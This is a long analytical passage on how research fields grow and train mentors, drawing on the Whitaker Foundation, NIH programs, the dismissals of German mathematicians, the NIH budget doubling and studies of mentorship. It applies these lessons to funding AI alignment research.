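Uncas Whitaker, an engineer and lawyer, did not want his foundation to last forever. Its founding papers suggested spending the whole endowment within 40 years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise*. In 1991 its governing committee decided to close in 2006, which gave the staff 15 years to plan for universities to manage without the foundation. Annual spending rose from $14 million to $60–70 million, according to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*.

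By the end, the foundation had awarded $805 million, more than $710 million of it in biomedical engineering. It gave research grants to nearly 1,500 faculty members starting their careers and fellowships to over 400 graduate students. The number of biomedical engineering departments almost tripled in the last ten years, to about 75.

It is less clear how many of those departments opened because of Whitaker. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits it with spurring 30, while Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* gives a figure of 38 for the foundation's awards. The two sources may have counted different things. Either number is large for a field of 75 departments, but a university that competes for money to open a department already wants one, and some would have found the money elsewhere.

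The foundation concentrated its department grants on a few universities but spread its grants to individuals widely. Michigan announced in *$3 million for biomedical engineering department, research center* that it was one of only eight universities to have won a development award since 1989. The 1,500 faculty grants, by contrast, come to about 20 for every department that existed in 2006. Many of the recipients must have worked in other departments or left by then. Even so, the foundation was helping to produce professors while universities were creating posts for them, whereas the Science Development grants mostly helped universities compete for existing professors.

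Whitaker's last large grants paid for buildings and research facilities that universities would keep. Five universities shared $17 million for buildings in the final round, and Purdue broke ground on its building in 2003. Boston University's last task under its grant was to open shared research facilities. At the reception, the university's president called the department "one of the top programs" in the field, according to Boston University's *A Milestone for Biomedical Engineering*, but a university's president is not an impartial judge of its departments, especially at such an event.

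Outsiders disagreed about what would happen next. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had opened an institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering in 2002. By 2006 the institute's budget was nearly $297 million, more than four times Whitaker's annual spending. The institute's director told the Washington Examiner that the foundation had served its purpose and had supported the field "beyond its nascent period". Another person interviewed for the same article, *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*, feared that the closure and tight NIH budgets together could have a "tremendously chilling effect" on biomedical research.

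People who had not yet become professors probably had the most to lose, because the foundation's grants to new faculty were the hardest to replace. GAO had pointed out in the 1970s that young scientists struggle to compete with established ones when reviewers compare their proposals. A government institute with four times the money may therefore do less for a new assistant professor than a small foundation that reserves grants for new faculty.

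Whitaker's totals cover posts, grants and buildings. They don't measure how many extra doctorates its departments awarded, or whether their research was any better. They are therefore weaker evidence about quality than Drew's comparison, even though Whitaker spent more money over a longer time.

### Concentrating money or spreading it

| Program | Money (in dollars of the time) | Recipients | How the funder chose | What remained |
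|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA computing office, 1962–70 | About $150 million | Mainly groups at a few leading universities | Program managers' own judgment | Strong departments that later had less money for basic research |
| Science Development, 1965–72 | About $230 million | Just over 100 institutions | Potential to improve | Better research and students in funded departments, few extra doctorates |
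| Whitaker Foundation, to 2006 | Over $710 million in its field | Nearly 1,500 faculty; 30 to 38 new departments | Competitions | About 75 departments in the field, 13 new buildings |

The case for concentration is mostly about training. If research taste passes from person to person, students should learn more in the few places where several leading researchers work together, and ARPA funded such places. The risk is that everyone learns the same taste. If most of a field's researchers train in three departments, they will find it hard to notice when all three are wrong about something.

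Spreading money creates more posts and more variety, but the posts can quickly outnumber the people trained to fill them, as they did in computer science. In 1970, 58 new computer science PhDs took academic jobs. If that number rose steadily from about 11 in 1966, the total over those five years was about 170. In the same period, roughly 25 new departments began awarding doctorates. With ten professors each, they would have needed 250 people, before the older departments or undergraduate colleges hired anyone. The new departments must have hired many people with doctorates in other fields.

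The professors may still have been good, since many mathematicians and electrical engineers knew a good deal about computing, just as Delbrück's physics was useful in biology. Drawing on neighboring fields probably works less well when a new field has no close neighbors, or when it is trying to change some of their habits.

Departments also have to compete with companies for their own graduates. In 1975, 57% of new computing PhDs took academic jobs, but by 1995 only 37% did, and universities worried about who would train the next generation. Meanwhile, the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from 89 in 1966 to 42,000 in 1986, then fell sharply, partly because some universities steered students into other subjects to relieve overloaded computer science departments.

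The System Development Corporation, a nonprofit that wrote software for air defense, trained more than 10,000 people in computer systems by 1963, and 6,000 of them left for other employers. It accepted these departures and chose not to match the higher salaries other employers offered, because it saw itself as partly "a university for programmers". AI companies that train alignment researchers could also accept such departures, though losing a researcher does more harm when there are so few.

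American computing used both strategies. ARPA supported a few large groups, NSF supported individual researchers at many universities, and the Navy looked for new people. The National Research Council thought that having several agencies was one reason for the field's success, because they covered more approaches than one agency would have. That seems right, but it also makes ARPA a poor guide for a funder acting alone, because ARPA could fund narrowly only while other agencies funded more broadly.

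### What alignment has in universities

Alignment has no equivalent of the 56 computer science departments of 1975. University alignment researchers mostly work in groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, within existing departments, usually computer science. Their students normally earn doctorates in computer science, so official statistics can't show how many people finish a doctorate in alignment each year.

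Governments have started to fund this work directly. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute announced a global fund of over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*). The fund grew after other funders joined, and the institute says its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with a maximum of £1 million each. The average award is about £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers for a few years.

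The same institute runs smaller schemes for related subjects. Its Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000, chosen from over 300 applications, for protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks. Most of that work is probably not alignment research.

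These are small sums by historical standards. The Alignment Project's first round was roughly $35 million, about a third of what Whitaker spent in one of its later years, adjusted for inflation. The average Science Development grant to one of the 31 universities would be worth over $50 million today. But alignment is a much smaller subject than all of a university's sciences, and the fund is barely a year old. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that a second round would follow later in the year.

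The fund spreads its money more widely than ARPA did. Its first projects are in eight countries and include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams could apply as well as universities, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. In a UK government statement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI said that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That is a good reason to spread money, though the teams' independence depends partly on whether their next grant needs OpenAI's support. An advisory board of outside experts, which ARPA's program managers did not have, leads the project. Its members include the AI researcher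 Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

The fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and supported 60 of them, or about 7.5% (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Many established researchers are evidently willing to work on alignment if someone pays them. Some applicants were no doubt attracted by the money and would do ordinary computer science under a new name, a familiar problem in any well-funded subject. But even if only a quarter of the applications were good, the fund turned away about 140 good projects.

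Project grants differ from the three American programs mainly in what universities have to do in return. A project grant usually pays for research by someone who already has a job. When it ends, the university need not employ another alignment professor or keep teaching the subject. Whitaker's department grants and the larger Science Development grants left universities with professors, buildings and courses that they then had to maintain.

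Project grants won't produce many mentors soon either. If all 60 teams were led by professors who each graduated one PhD student every four years, like the engineering professors in the earlier study, they would produce 15 PhD graduates a year. That is about a tenth of the number of people the technical AI safety workforce has been adding each year. A student who started in autumn 2026 would finish around 2031, and would need longer to become a professor. Computer science also grew slowly. Eight years after ARPA's office opened in 1962, American and Canadian universities were still producing only about 110 computing PhD graduates a year. A ten-week fellowship brings new people into a field much sooner, but they then need supervisors.

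Professors who move into alignment from other subjects are the faster source of mentors. A complexity theorist who wins a first alignment grant already knows how to supervise a thesis and can take on a student at once. But for the first few years, the professor and student will both be learning which alignment problems are worth working on.

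## Comparison groups and funding shocks in biomedical research

A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to its participants and what would have happened to them without it. If 80 of a program's 100 graduates become researchers, but 65 would have done so anyway, the program added 15 researchers. Counting graduates or funded departments doesn't measure this effect, because it doesn't show how many there would have been without the program.

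An alumni list shows only the 80. To estimate the 65, economists need similar people who did not take part, and near-miss applicants are often the best available. They wanted the same place and got through the early rounds of selection, so they share much of the participants' ambition and ability. Comparing participants with a random sample of other scientists would credit the program with strengths its participants already had. Near misses are still an imperfect match, because selectors try to take the better applicants.

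### Young doctors at NIH during the Vietnam War

From 1953 NIH, the American medical research agency, ran the Associate Training Program, which brought young doctors to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to do research under its scientists for two or three years. The program grew about 15% a year, from about 15 associates at the start to 229 at its peak in 1973. Associates joined the Public Health Service as officers, so their time at NIH counted as military service. Competition for places became intense in the late 1960s, when the military was drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. About a fifth of eligible medical students applied in 1963. By 1971 the share may have been close to four-fifths, though that figure is anecdotal.

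Nine of the doctors who attended the program between 1955 and 1973 won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. An earlier study found that attendees were twice as likely to become department chairs as randomly chosen medical school professors. But those professors may not have applied to NIH or wanted to do research.

Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, had a better comparison group, applicants who reached the interview but did not attend. In 2015 NIH's archivist found boxes of these applicants' index cards, which historians had thought destroyed. The study covers 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and got an interview, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. It follows the careers of all but 13 of them to 2017, when the youngest was 65.

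The raw differences are large. After training, 69% of attendees took a research job, compared with 46% of non-attendees. Attendees published an average of 77.8 papers over their independent careers, compared with 37.3 for non-attendees. Attendees trained an average of 0.76 people who later won an R01, NIH's main grant for independent researchers, compared with 0.21 for non-attendees. Seven attendees in the sample won Nobel Prizes, and no non-attendees did.

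But the attendees had looked stronger when they applied. They had published 1.0 papers on average, compared with 0.6 for the others, and were almost twice as likely to have studied at Harvard. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to doctors whose records made them unlikely to end up in the group they were in.

Suppose 100 applicants to a program have published and 100 have not, and the program takes 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. Among published applicants, 80% of those who attend and 60% of those who don't become researchers. Among unpublished applicants, the figures are 50% and 30%. Attending therefore raises the chances in both groups by 20 percentage points. Overall, 70% of attendees and 37.5% of non-attendees become researchers. This gap of 32.5 points is larger than the effect of attending because most attendees had published and most non-attendees had not.

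Reweighting counts each published non-attendee five times, because only one in five published applicants did not attend, and each unpublished attendee two and a half times. Applying the same rule to everyone else makes both groups half published and half unpublished. The rates are then 65% and 45%, which gives the correct difference of 20 percentage points.

### What the reweighted estimates show

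Azoulay and colleagues used many characteristics besides publication, including medical school, honors, the hospital where each doctor planned to train, and how many NIH institutes he applied to. For lifetime output, they also accounted for doctors who left research as soon as their training ended.

| Effect of attending | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| First job in research | +21 points | +17 points |
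| Last job in research | +22 points | +19 points |
| Publications | +92% | +64% |
| Citations | +132% | +78% |
| Trainees who later won an R01 | +141% | +62% |

The first column differs slightly from the raw gaps because it adjusts for graduation year and for having a PhD. For most measures of output, reweighting removes a quarter to a half of the gap, so an evaluation without it would have greatly exaggerated the program's effect. The remaining gaps are still large for two or three years of training.

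For a growing field, the extra trainees matter most because they raise c, the number of future mentors each mentor produces. But the estimate of extra trainees is one of the less secure ones. With a simpler set of weights, it falls to 35% and could be due to chance.

The training also changed what kind of research the doctors did. Among those who published at all, attendees wrote 120% more papers in basic science and 54% more in translational research, which links laboratory work to the treatment of patients. They wrote only 12% more clinical papers, a difference that could be due to chance. Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown, for example, saw patients with inherited high cholesterol at NIH's hospital. They traced the disease to missing receptors in work that led towards statins, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 1985.

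These differences lasted for the rest of the doctors' careers, which suggests that a few years of working with good researchers can teach research taste as well as technique. If so, a large program, like ARPA's few departments, risks teaching everyone the same taste.

### Could the selectors have spotted talent?

Reweighting can correct only for recorded differences. If interviewers noticed promise that didn't show in a doctor's file, the program's estimated effect still includes the effect of that promise.

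The selectors themselves doubted that they could identify future scientists. Donald Fredrickson, who helped choose associates and later directed NIH, called it "extremely difficult" because so few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, who went on to win a Nobel Prize, thought his literature degree had helped him get selected more than his interest in hormones had. His interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

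A natural experiment in Texas also casts doubt on interviews. In 1979 the state legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more students, all of whom it had interviewed and rejected. They did about as well as their classmates in academic and clinical work, and were no more likely to drop out. In the selection formula, the predictive validity of those interviews must have been close to zero.

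The final choice at NIH was not random. At the interview stage, doctors with two or more publications were 20% more likely to get in than those with none. NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary of the study for general readers, suggests that the choice still depended more on the vagaries of interviewing than on hidden research ability, which may be true. No record of offers survives, so some non-attendees may have turned down a place because they were less interested in research.

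Azoulay and colleagues looked separately at applicants who had published nothing, and so gave interviewers little to go on. Among them, attending raised later publications by 68% for those from ordinary medical schools and 170% for those from the top ten. Another calculation suggests that unrecorded differences between applicants would have to matter about 1.7 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole effect on publications. Hidden talent probably explains some of the gap, but it would have to matter a great deal and be very easy to see in an interview to explain all of it.

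The effect of longer training is harder to interpret. Doctors who stayed for two years published 49% more than non-attendees, and those who stayed for three or more published 106% more. The extra time may have helped, but supervisors had also seen two years of their work by then and could encourage the best to stay. If talent is hard to judge at admission and easier to judge later, it makes sense for a training program to offer many short places and extend them for the most promising trainees.

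### Why NIH may be a hard model to copy

Attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall than non-attendees, so most non-attendees also trained in research elsewhere. The study compares training at NIH with training at other institutions, and its results depend on how good those alternatives were. For men who applied in 1973–75, the effect on publications was only 15% and could be due to chance, though attendees were still more likely to take research jobs. Azoulay and colleagues think the most likely reason for the smaller effect is that good training had become available at other institutions.

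Growth does not seem to have weakened the program. People usually applied two years ahead, so those who applied in 1970–72 would have arrived when the program was near its largest, and attending still raised their publications by 77%. The figure for 1965–69 applicants was 103%, but the sample includes only 78 non-attendees from those years, so the difference is weak evidence that the program's effect declined.

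The draft gave NIH an unusual pool of applicants, many of them able doctors who had never planned to do research. Anthony Fauci, who later ran NIH's institute for infectious diseases, said that without the program he would probably have been practicing medicine in Manhattan. People who apply for alignment fellowships have usually decided to try research already, so a fellowship is less likely to change their careers.

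NIH also had an extraordinary concentration of scientists and gave associates a good deal of freedom. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate there, thought associates should choose their own problems and not be "servants" to their supervisors' research. The campus offered evening courses in basic science.

Finally, the associates could find jobs that used their training, because American medical schools more than doubled their faculty between 1975 and 2005. If NIH had trained them just before a long hiring freeze, as physics departments did with their students before 1970, fewer would have stayed in research.

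### When students lose their professors

The NIH study can't separate the effect of mentor quality from the effects of everything else on campus. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) comes closer to isolating that effect by studying mathematics students in Nazi Germany.

In April 1933 the German government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 18.3% of the country's mathematics professors, among them John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none. Most of those dismissed soon left the country, so they could not keep supervising their students unofficially.

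Normally the best students go to the best departments, which makes it hard to tell what the professors add. Here the government changed the quality of some departments by dismissing professors, for reasons unrelated to their students' talent. Waldinger followed everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compared how students' results changed in departments with and without dismissals.

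Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. Studying in a department one standard deviation better raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), students of highly cited supervisors suffered most.

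Some of this effect may come from disruption. A student who loses a supervisor halfway through a thesis loses time and encouragement as well as expertise, and might do worse than someone who had a weaker supervisor all along. Still, the result is worrying for a field that grows by sending newcomers to less able mentors, because teacher quality mattered a great deal even for these highly selected students.

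*Peer Effects in Science*, which also used the dismissals, found that professors' productivity was affected by the quality of their co-authors but not by the quality of their department. Established scientists can evidently work well with people elsewhere. Newcomers don't yet have collaborators elsewhere, so they gain more from strong researchers in the same building.

### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

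Another way to deal with selection is to compare applicants who scored just above a funder's cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so a jump in later output at the cutoff is probably an effect of the award. Economists call this a regression discontinuity.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied this method to NIH fellowships for postdocs, researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate. Using all applications from 1980 to 2000, they found that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. In an earlier working paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, they found that an ordinary research grant increased publications by only 7%. They suggested that many applicants whom the NIH turned down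 found funding elsewhere.

Grants to young scientists in Russia had even less effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners in medicine with rejected applicants and found no difference in how much their publications or citations grew. Adding similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small benefit, but the paper attributes it to winners' higher productivity before they applied.

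The Associate Training Program probably had larger effects because it changed participants' lives more. It moved doctors to a new place with new mentors, and many would otherwise have treated patients. The postdocs in Jacob and Lefgren's study already had doctorates and were committed to research, and those who were rejected could often do similar work with other funding. A cutoff study also measures the effect on borderline applicants, who may gain more or less than the strongest ones.

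A fellowship should therefore most help people who could not otherwise find a good mentor or would have left for another career. Alignment programs could find out how many of their fellows fit this description by tracking rejected applicants. Azoulay and colleagues urge programs with more applicants than places to plan their evaluation from the start, and regret that medicine relies on randomized trials but rarely uses them to evaluate its own training. A program that can't separate its borderline applicants could choose among them by lottery, which would cost almost nothing and give it an excellent comparison group.

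### A budget that doubled in five years

Even if training places are valuable, a field can add them too quickly. Congress raised NIH's budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and zero in 2007, by which time inflation had cut the budget's real value by about 11%.

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, explain the damage with the accelerator model, which economists developed to explain why companies' investment swings more than their sales. A company that expects to sell more orders many extra machines at once. When it has enough, it only replaces worn-out ones, so orders collapse even though sales are still high.

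In science, recruits play the part of new machines. If K is the number of researchers in a field and a fraction δ leaves each year, the number of recruits it needs in year t is

recruits = K(t) − (1 − δ)·K(t − 1)

A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% a year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To double in five years by adding 200 people a year, it needs 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. If it then stops growing, it needs only 100 in the sixth year to replace those who leave, so recruitment falls by about two-thirds without any budget cut.

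If funding then shrinks enough to reduce the field by 10% over three years, the field can take only about 30 recruits a year, a tenth of the number at the peak, while people who began training during the boom are still entering the job market. In the slower case, where the field doubles over ten years, recruitment peaks at 195 a year and falls by about half when growth stops. That drop is still painful, but fewer people have planned their careers around jobs that no longer exist.

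### What happened to young researchers

Senior scientists run biomedical laboratories, but graduate students and postdocs do most of the experiments. When funding increases, laboratories can hire postdocs much faster than universities can create professorships. The number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% during the doubling, while the number of senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13%.

That gap is modest, and the imbalance between postdocs and academic jobs had existed for years. There were roughly two postdocs for every four tenured professors in 1987, and about three for every four in 1999. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30% of postdocs in the 2000s to get academic research posts.

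The trouble was clearest in the competition for R01s and similar grants, which young scientists usually need to run their own laboratories:

| Year | Applications from people new to NIH grants | Awards to them | Their success rate | Success rate of previously funded researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 6,817 | 1,545 | 22.7% | 35.0% |
| 2003 | 8,377 | 1,720 | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 2006 | 9,399 | 1,384 | 14.7% | 23.6% |

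By 2006 NIH was giving newcomers fewer grants than before its budget doubled, even though that budget was still much larger in real terms. One reason is that the average new award had grown from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006, not adjusted for inflation. Senior people suffered too, and NIH cut the number of research leaders on its own staff by 9%.

One might expect fewer applications when the chance of winning falls, but they kept rising. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a simple model. Suppose a grant is worth V to a researcher, a proposal costs c to write (not the c of the growth equation), and each proposal has a probability p of winning. The researcher can use only one grant, so a second proposal helps only if it wins and the first does not. It is worth writing if

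p·(1 − p)·V > c

If a grant is worth ten times the effort of writing a proposal, a top researcher with a 90% chance of winning should write only one. A second proposal helps only if the first fails and the second wins, so its expected value is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9 times the effort of writing it. When money becomes scarce and the same researcher's chance falls to 60%, that figure rises to 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4, and a second proposal is well worth writing. A researcher with very little chance of winning should write none.

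The average winner of a new grant needed 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The senior researchers who write these applications are also the field's mentors, so a funding squeeze probably reduces mentor capacity before anyone loses a job. Freeman and Van Reenen thought a squeeze might also make science more conservative, because people propose manageable, fashionable projects when they can't risk a rejection.

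Young scientists were also waiting longer for independence. The average age at a first R01 was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. The trend began decades before the doubling, so the doubling did not cause it, but NIH did not use the extra money to reverse it. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that when proposals are equally good, the younger scientist should win, because scientists also learn from doing the funded work and a younger one has more years left to use what they learn. A researcher who becomes independent at 35 can also supervise students for seven more years than one who does so at 42.

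### Did the extra money improve research?

The doubling looks better if one considers only the years up to 2003. Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, report that NIH was by then making 47% more awards than before, with a steady success rate of around 30% across its research grants. They also tested whether the money had made postdocs more productive. Using surveys of 3,669 postdocs, they compared changes among biomedical postdocs between 1995 and 2001–03 with changes among postdocs in other sciences over the same years.

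Biomedical postdocs stayed in their posts about six months longer than the others. Some of that time may have been useful training, but much of it was probably waiting. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* cites earlier research in which longer postdocs were not associated with better academic jobs.

Hur and colleagues found no significant change in papers per person, which is fairly good news about dilution. Their best estimate is an increase of about 9%, with a margin of error from a 3% fall to a 23% rise. A large drop in average output is therefore unlikely, even though biomedical research was expanding quickly. With more postdocs publishing at about the same rate, total output should have risen.

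Postdocs who were permanent residents of the United States published about 44% more papers without staying significantly longer. The sample included only 492 of them, and neither citizens nor visa holders showed a clear gain, so chance may explain part of the result. Hur and colleagues suggest that permanent residents are a more selected group with stronger incentives. The study counts papers but doesn't assess their quality. It also ends before the budget stalled, so it can't show what happened to these postdocs afterwards.

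Evidence on total output is less encouraging. American biomedical laboratories published steadily more papers after 1999, but the growth didn't speed up. Paper counts don't measure quality, and a project that began in 2003 might not be published for several years. Freeman and Van Reenen admit that the doubling may have produced more and better science than these counts show. Their main complaint is that the same money could have achieved more if it had been spent more evenly.

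### The case for steady growth

That complaint rests on convex adjustment costs, meaning that doubling the speed of change more than doubles the cost. Opening five laboratories at once is likely to disrupt a university more than five times as much as opening one, because all five need experienced staff, space and equipment at the same time. Mentoring probably works the same way once mentors are near capacity.

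Suppose that adding n researchers in a year causes n² units of disruption. Adding 1,000 people over five years, at 200 a year, causes 5 × 200², or 200,000 units. Adding them over ten years, at 100 a year, causes 10 × 100², or 100,000. Taking twice as long halves the total. If disruption were proportional to n, the total would be the same at either speed.

Freeman and Van Reenen concede in a note that a sudden jump in funding would be better if most costs were fixed, for example if a program had to write a curriculum once and could then teach any number of people. They also don't account for any special advantage of getting results early. This is a serious omission for alignment, because research that arrives after a dangerous system exists may be much less useful.

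It is easy to add the cost of waiting to the example. A field that adds N people at a steady rate over T years is short of N/2 of them on average during that time, so it loses N·T/2 years of research. If each lost year is worth v units, and adding n people in a year costs k·n² units, then

total cost = k·N²/T + v·N·T/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2kN/v)

With N = 1,000 and k = 1, the best period is ten years if v is 20 and five years if v is 80. Research that is four times as urgent therefore justifies growing twice as fast. The formula assumes disruption is only temporary. If hasty growth also leaves a field with worse judgment for a generation, the best pace is slower.

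Funders can also prepare for the end of growth while budgets are still rising. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology), Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding to every grant a small sum that universities would have to save and use to support researchers when budgets level off. Alignment funders could build a similar reserve, but it would protect researchers only if the funders did not invest it in AI companies' shares.

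## Statistical studies of mentors, crowding and peer review

The argument for steady growth depends on the idea that mentors teach less well when they have too many trainees. Researchers can check this for thousands of scientists by linking records of who supervised whom to the trainees' and mentors' later publications. Citation records also show how a field changes when its researchers publish more than anyone can read. These studies lack a natural experiment like the German dismissals or NIH's near-miss applicants, so they provide weaker evidence about what causes the patterns they find.

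### Do busy mentors train weaker researchers?

The Mathematics Genealogy Project is a database of mathematicians and their doctoral supervisors. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral used it in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010) to study 7,259 people who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by how many students each person later trained. They also made 1,000 random versions of the family tree of mentors and students, swapping students between mentors, to see what chance alone would produce.

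Students whose mentors trained only one or two people later trained 37% more students than chance would predict. Among mentors who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more people than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer. Prolific mentors may give each student less time as their careers go on, or ambitious students may seek out promising early-career supervisors and avoid those close to retirement. The data fit both explanations.

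In the same data, mathematicians who trained students regularly had about ten each, and that average hardly changed in 60 years. The share of graduates who became regular mentors changed a great deal with wars and research funding. Mathematics therefore seems to have expanded because more of its graduates became mentors.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied what students gain from an outstanding mentor, using data on 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. They matched future prizewinners with scientists whose records looked the same until the prize, and counted only the winners' students who graduated before it.

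After adjustment for other differences, these students were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize as the students of the matched mentors. They did best if they wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor and worked on different topics. They had evidently learned something more general than a promising topic. Ma and colleagues think it was tacit knowledge, including research taste.

For about ten years after graduation, however, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records, with 28 citations a year against 37, and they pulled ahead only later. A training program that judged mentors by their trainees' publications in the first few years could keep the wrong mentors.

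The matching may not account for able students who might notice promise in a mentor before it shows in citations. Famous mentors may also help their former students win prizes, though this is less of a problem for the result on mentor load. That result also agrees with the mathematicians' data, in which students did worse if their mentor had more students, and if they came later among that mentor's students.

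### Large groups: more dropouts, stronger survivors

Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, criticized earlier work for focusing on people who stayed in academia. They followed 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They defined a trainee's group as everyone the same mentor trained within five years of that trainee's graduation, and called the largest quarter of groups big and the smallest quarter small. A trainee "survived" if they trained at least one person in the 25 years after graduating.

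In physics in 1990, 61% of trainees from small groups stayed in academia, compared with 33% of those from big groups, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*. But among those who stayed, trainees from big groups received more citations a year, trained more people, and were more likely to be among the most-cited scientists in their field.

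Big-group survivors can outperform small-group survivors even when big-group trainees do worse overall. Suppose the 61 survivors from 100 small-group trainees train four people each, and the 33 survivors from 100 big-group trainees train five each. The small-group trainees then produce 244 new scientists in total, and the big-group trainees only 165. Xing and colleagues found this reversal for citations in all three fields and for trainees in two. In chemistry, big-group trainees trained more people even with the dropouts included.

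Big groups might produce strong survivors by driving out everyone else, or by giving a few people most of the mentor's attention. The second explanation has some support, because survivors in big groups had written more papers with their mentor during training than dropouts had, while small groups showed no noticeable difference. The finding that prizewinners' students did best with few joint papers concerned whole careers, so both results are consistent with students working closely with a mentor early on and becoming independent later.

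For a field short of mentors, the number of future mentors each mentor produces (c in the growth equation) matters more. At the physics survival rates, a mentor with four trainees produces 2.4 survivors and loses one or two, while a mentor with twelve produces 4.0 and loses eight. At these rates, a big group produces more survivors than a small one whenever it has more than 1.85 times as many trainees. Alignment programs have few mentors and turn away nearly all their applicants, so they might reasonably accept some additional dropouts, but not if the people who leave are as good as those who stay and just got less help.

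In the published version, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (2025), which covers about 1.5 million scientists, Xing, Ma and colleagues reported that the pattern also holds among institutions of different prestige. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* gives the study's main result as a 38 to 48% lower survival rate for trainees from large groups between the 1980s and 1995.

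The main weakness is that the family trees come from a website that volunteers fill in. Someone may list every past member of a famous laboratory, including those who left research, while a small group may appear only because one of its students became a professor and entered the mentor's name. That would make small groups look better at keeping people in research than they were. It could also help explain the 37% advantage for the students of mathematicians who trained only one or two people. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships are missing. They chose the three best-covered fields and compared trainees whose mentors had similar records, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

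Supervisors can also share students. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, and found that doctoral students with several supervisors later trained more students than those with one. Those whose supervisors came from very different specialties were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. Students with several supervisors may have been at richer universities, so the extra supervisors may not explain the whole difference. Still, adding a second supervisor is an easy precaution when the first is overloaded.

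### Do large fields renew their ideas more slowly?

A field can train every newcomer well and still suffer from its size. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that when a field publishes too many papers, attention shifts toward those that are already famous. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of a new paper by relating it to well-known ones, so authors learn to present their work that way, and an idea that fits nothing familiar has trouble getting published or read. New ideas also compete with one another. One can spread through the whole field if it has enough time before the next appears, but when many arrive at once, each reaches only a few people.

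Chu and Evans studied the effects of crowding using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of all citations when researchers published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when they published 100,000. Between those two points, the share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 44% to just over 20%.

The most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. Across subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that published 100,000. In a small field, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, papers got there in less than a year or not at all, which suggests that papers there no longer gained recognition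 gradually.

Part of the stability probably comes from chance mattering less when citation counts are high. If two papers are expected to get 20 and 25 citations next year, chance alone will put the lower one ahead about one time in five. With expected counts of 2,000 and 2,500, that would almost never happen. Top papers in large fields get more citations, so their ranking would be steadier even if readers behaved as they do in small fields.

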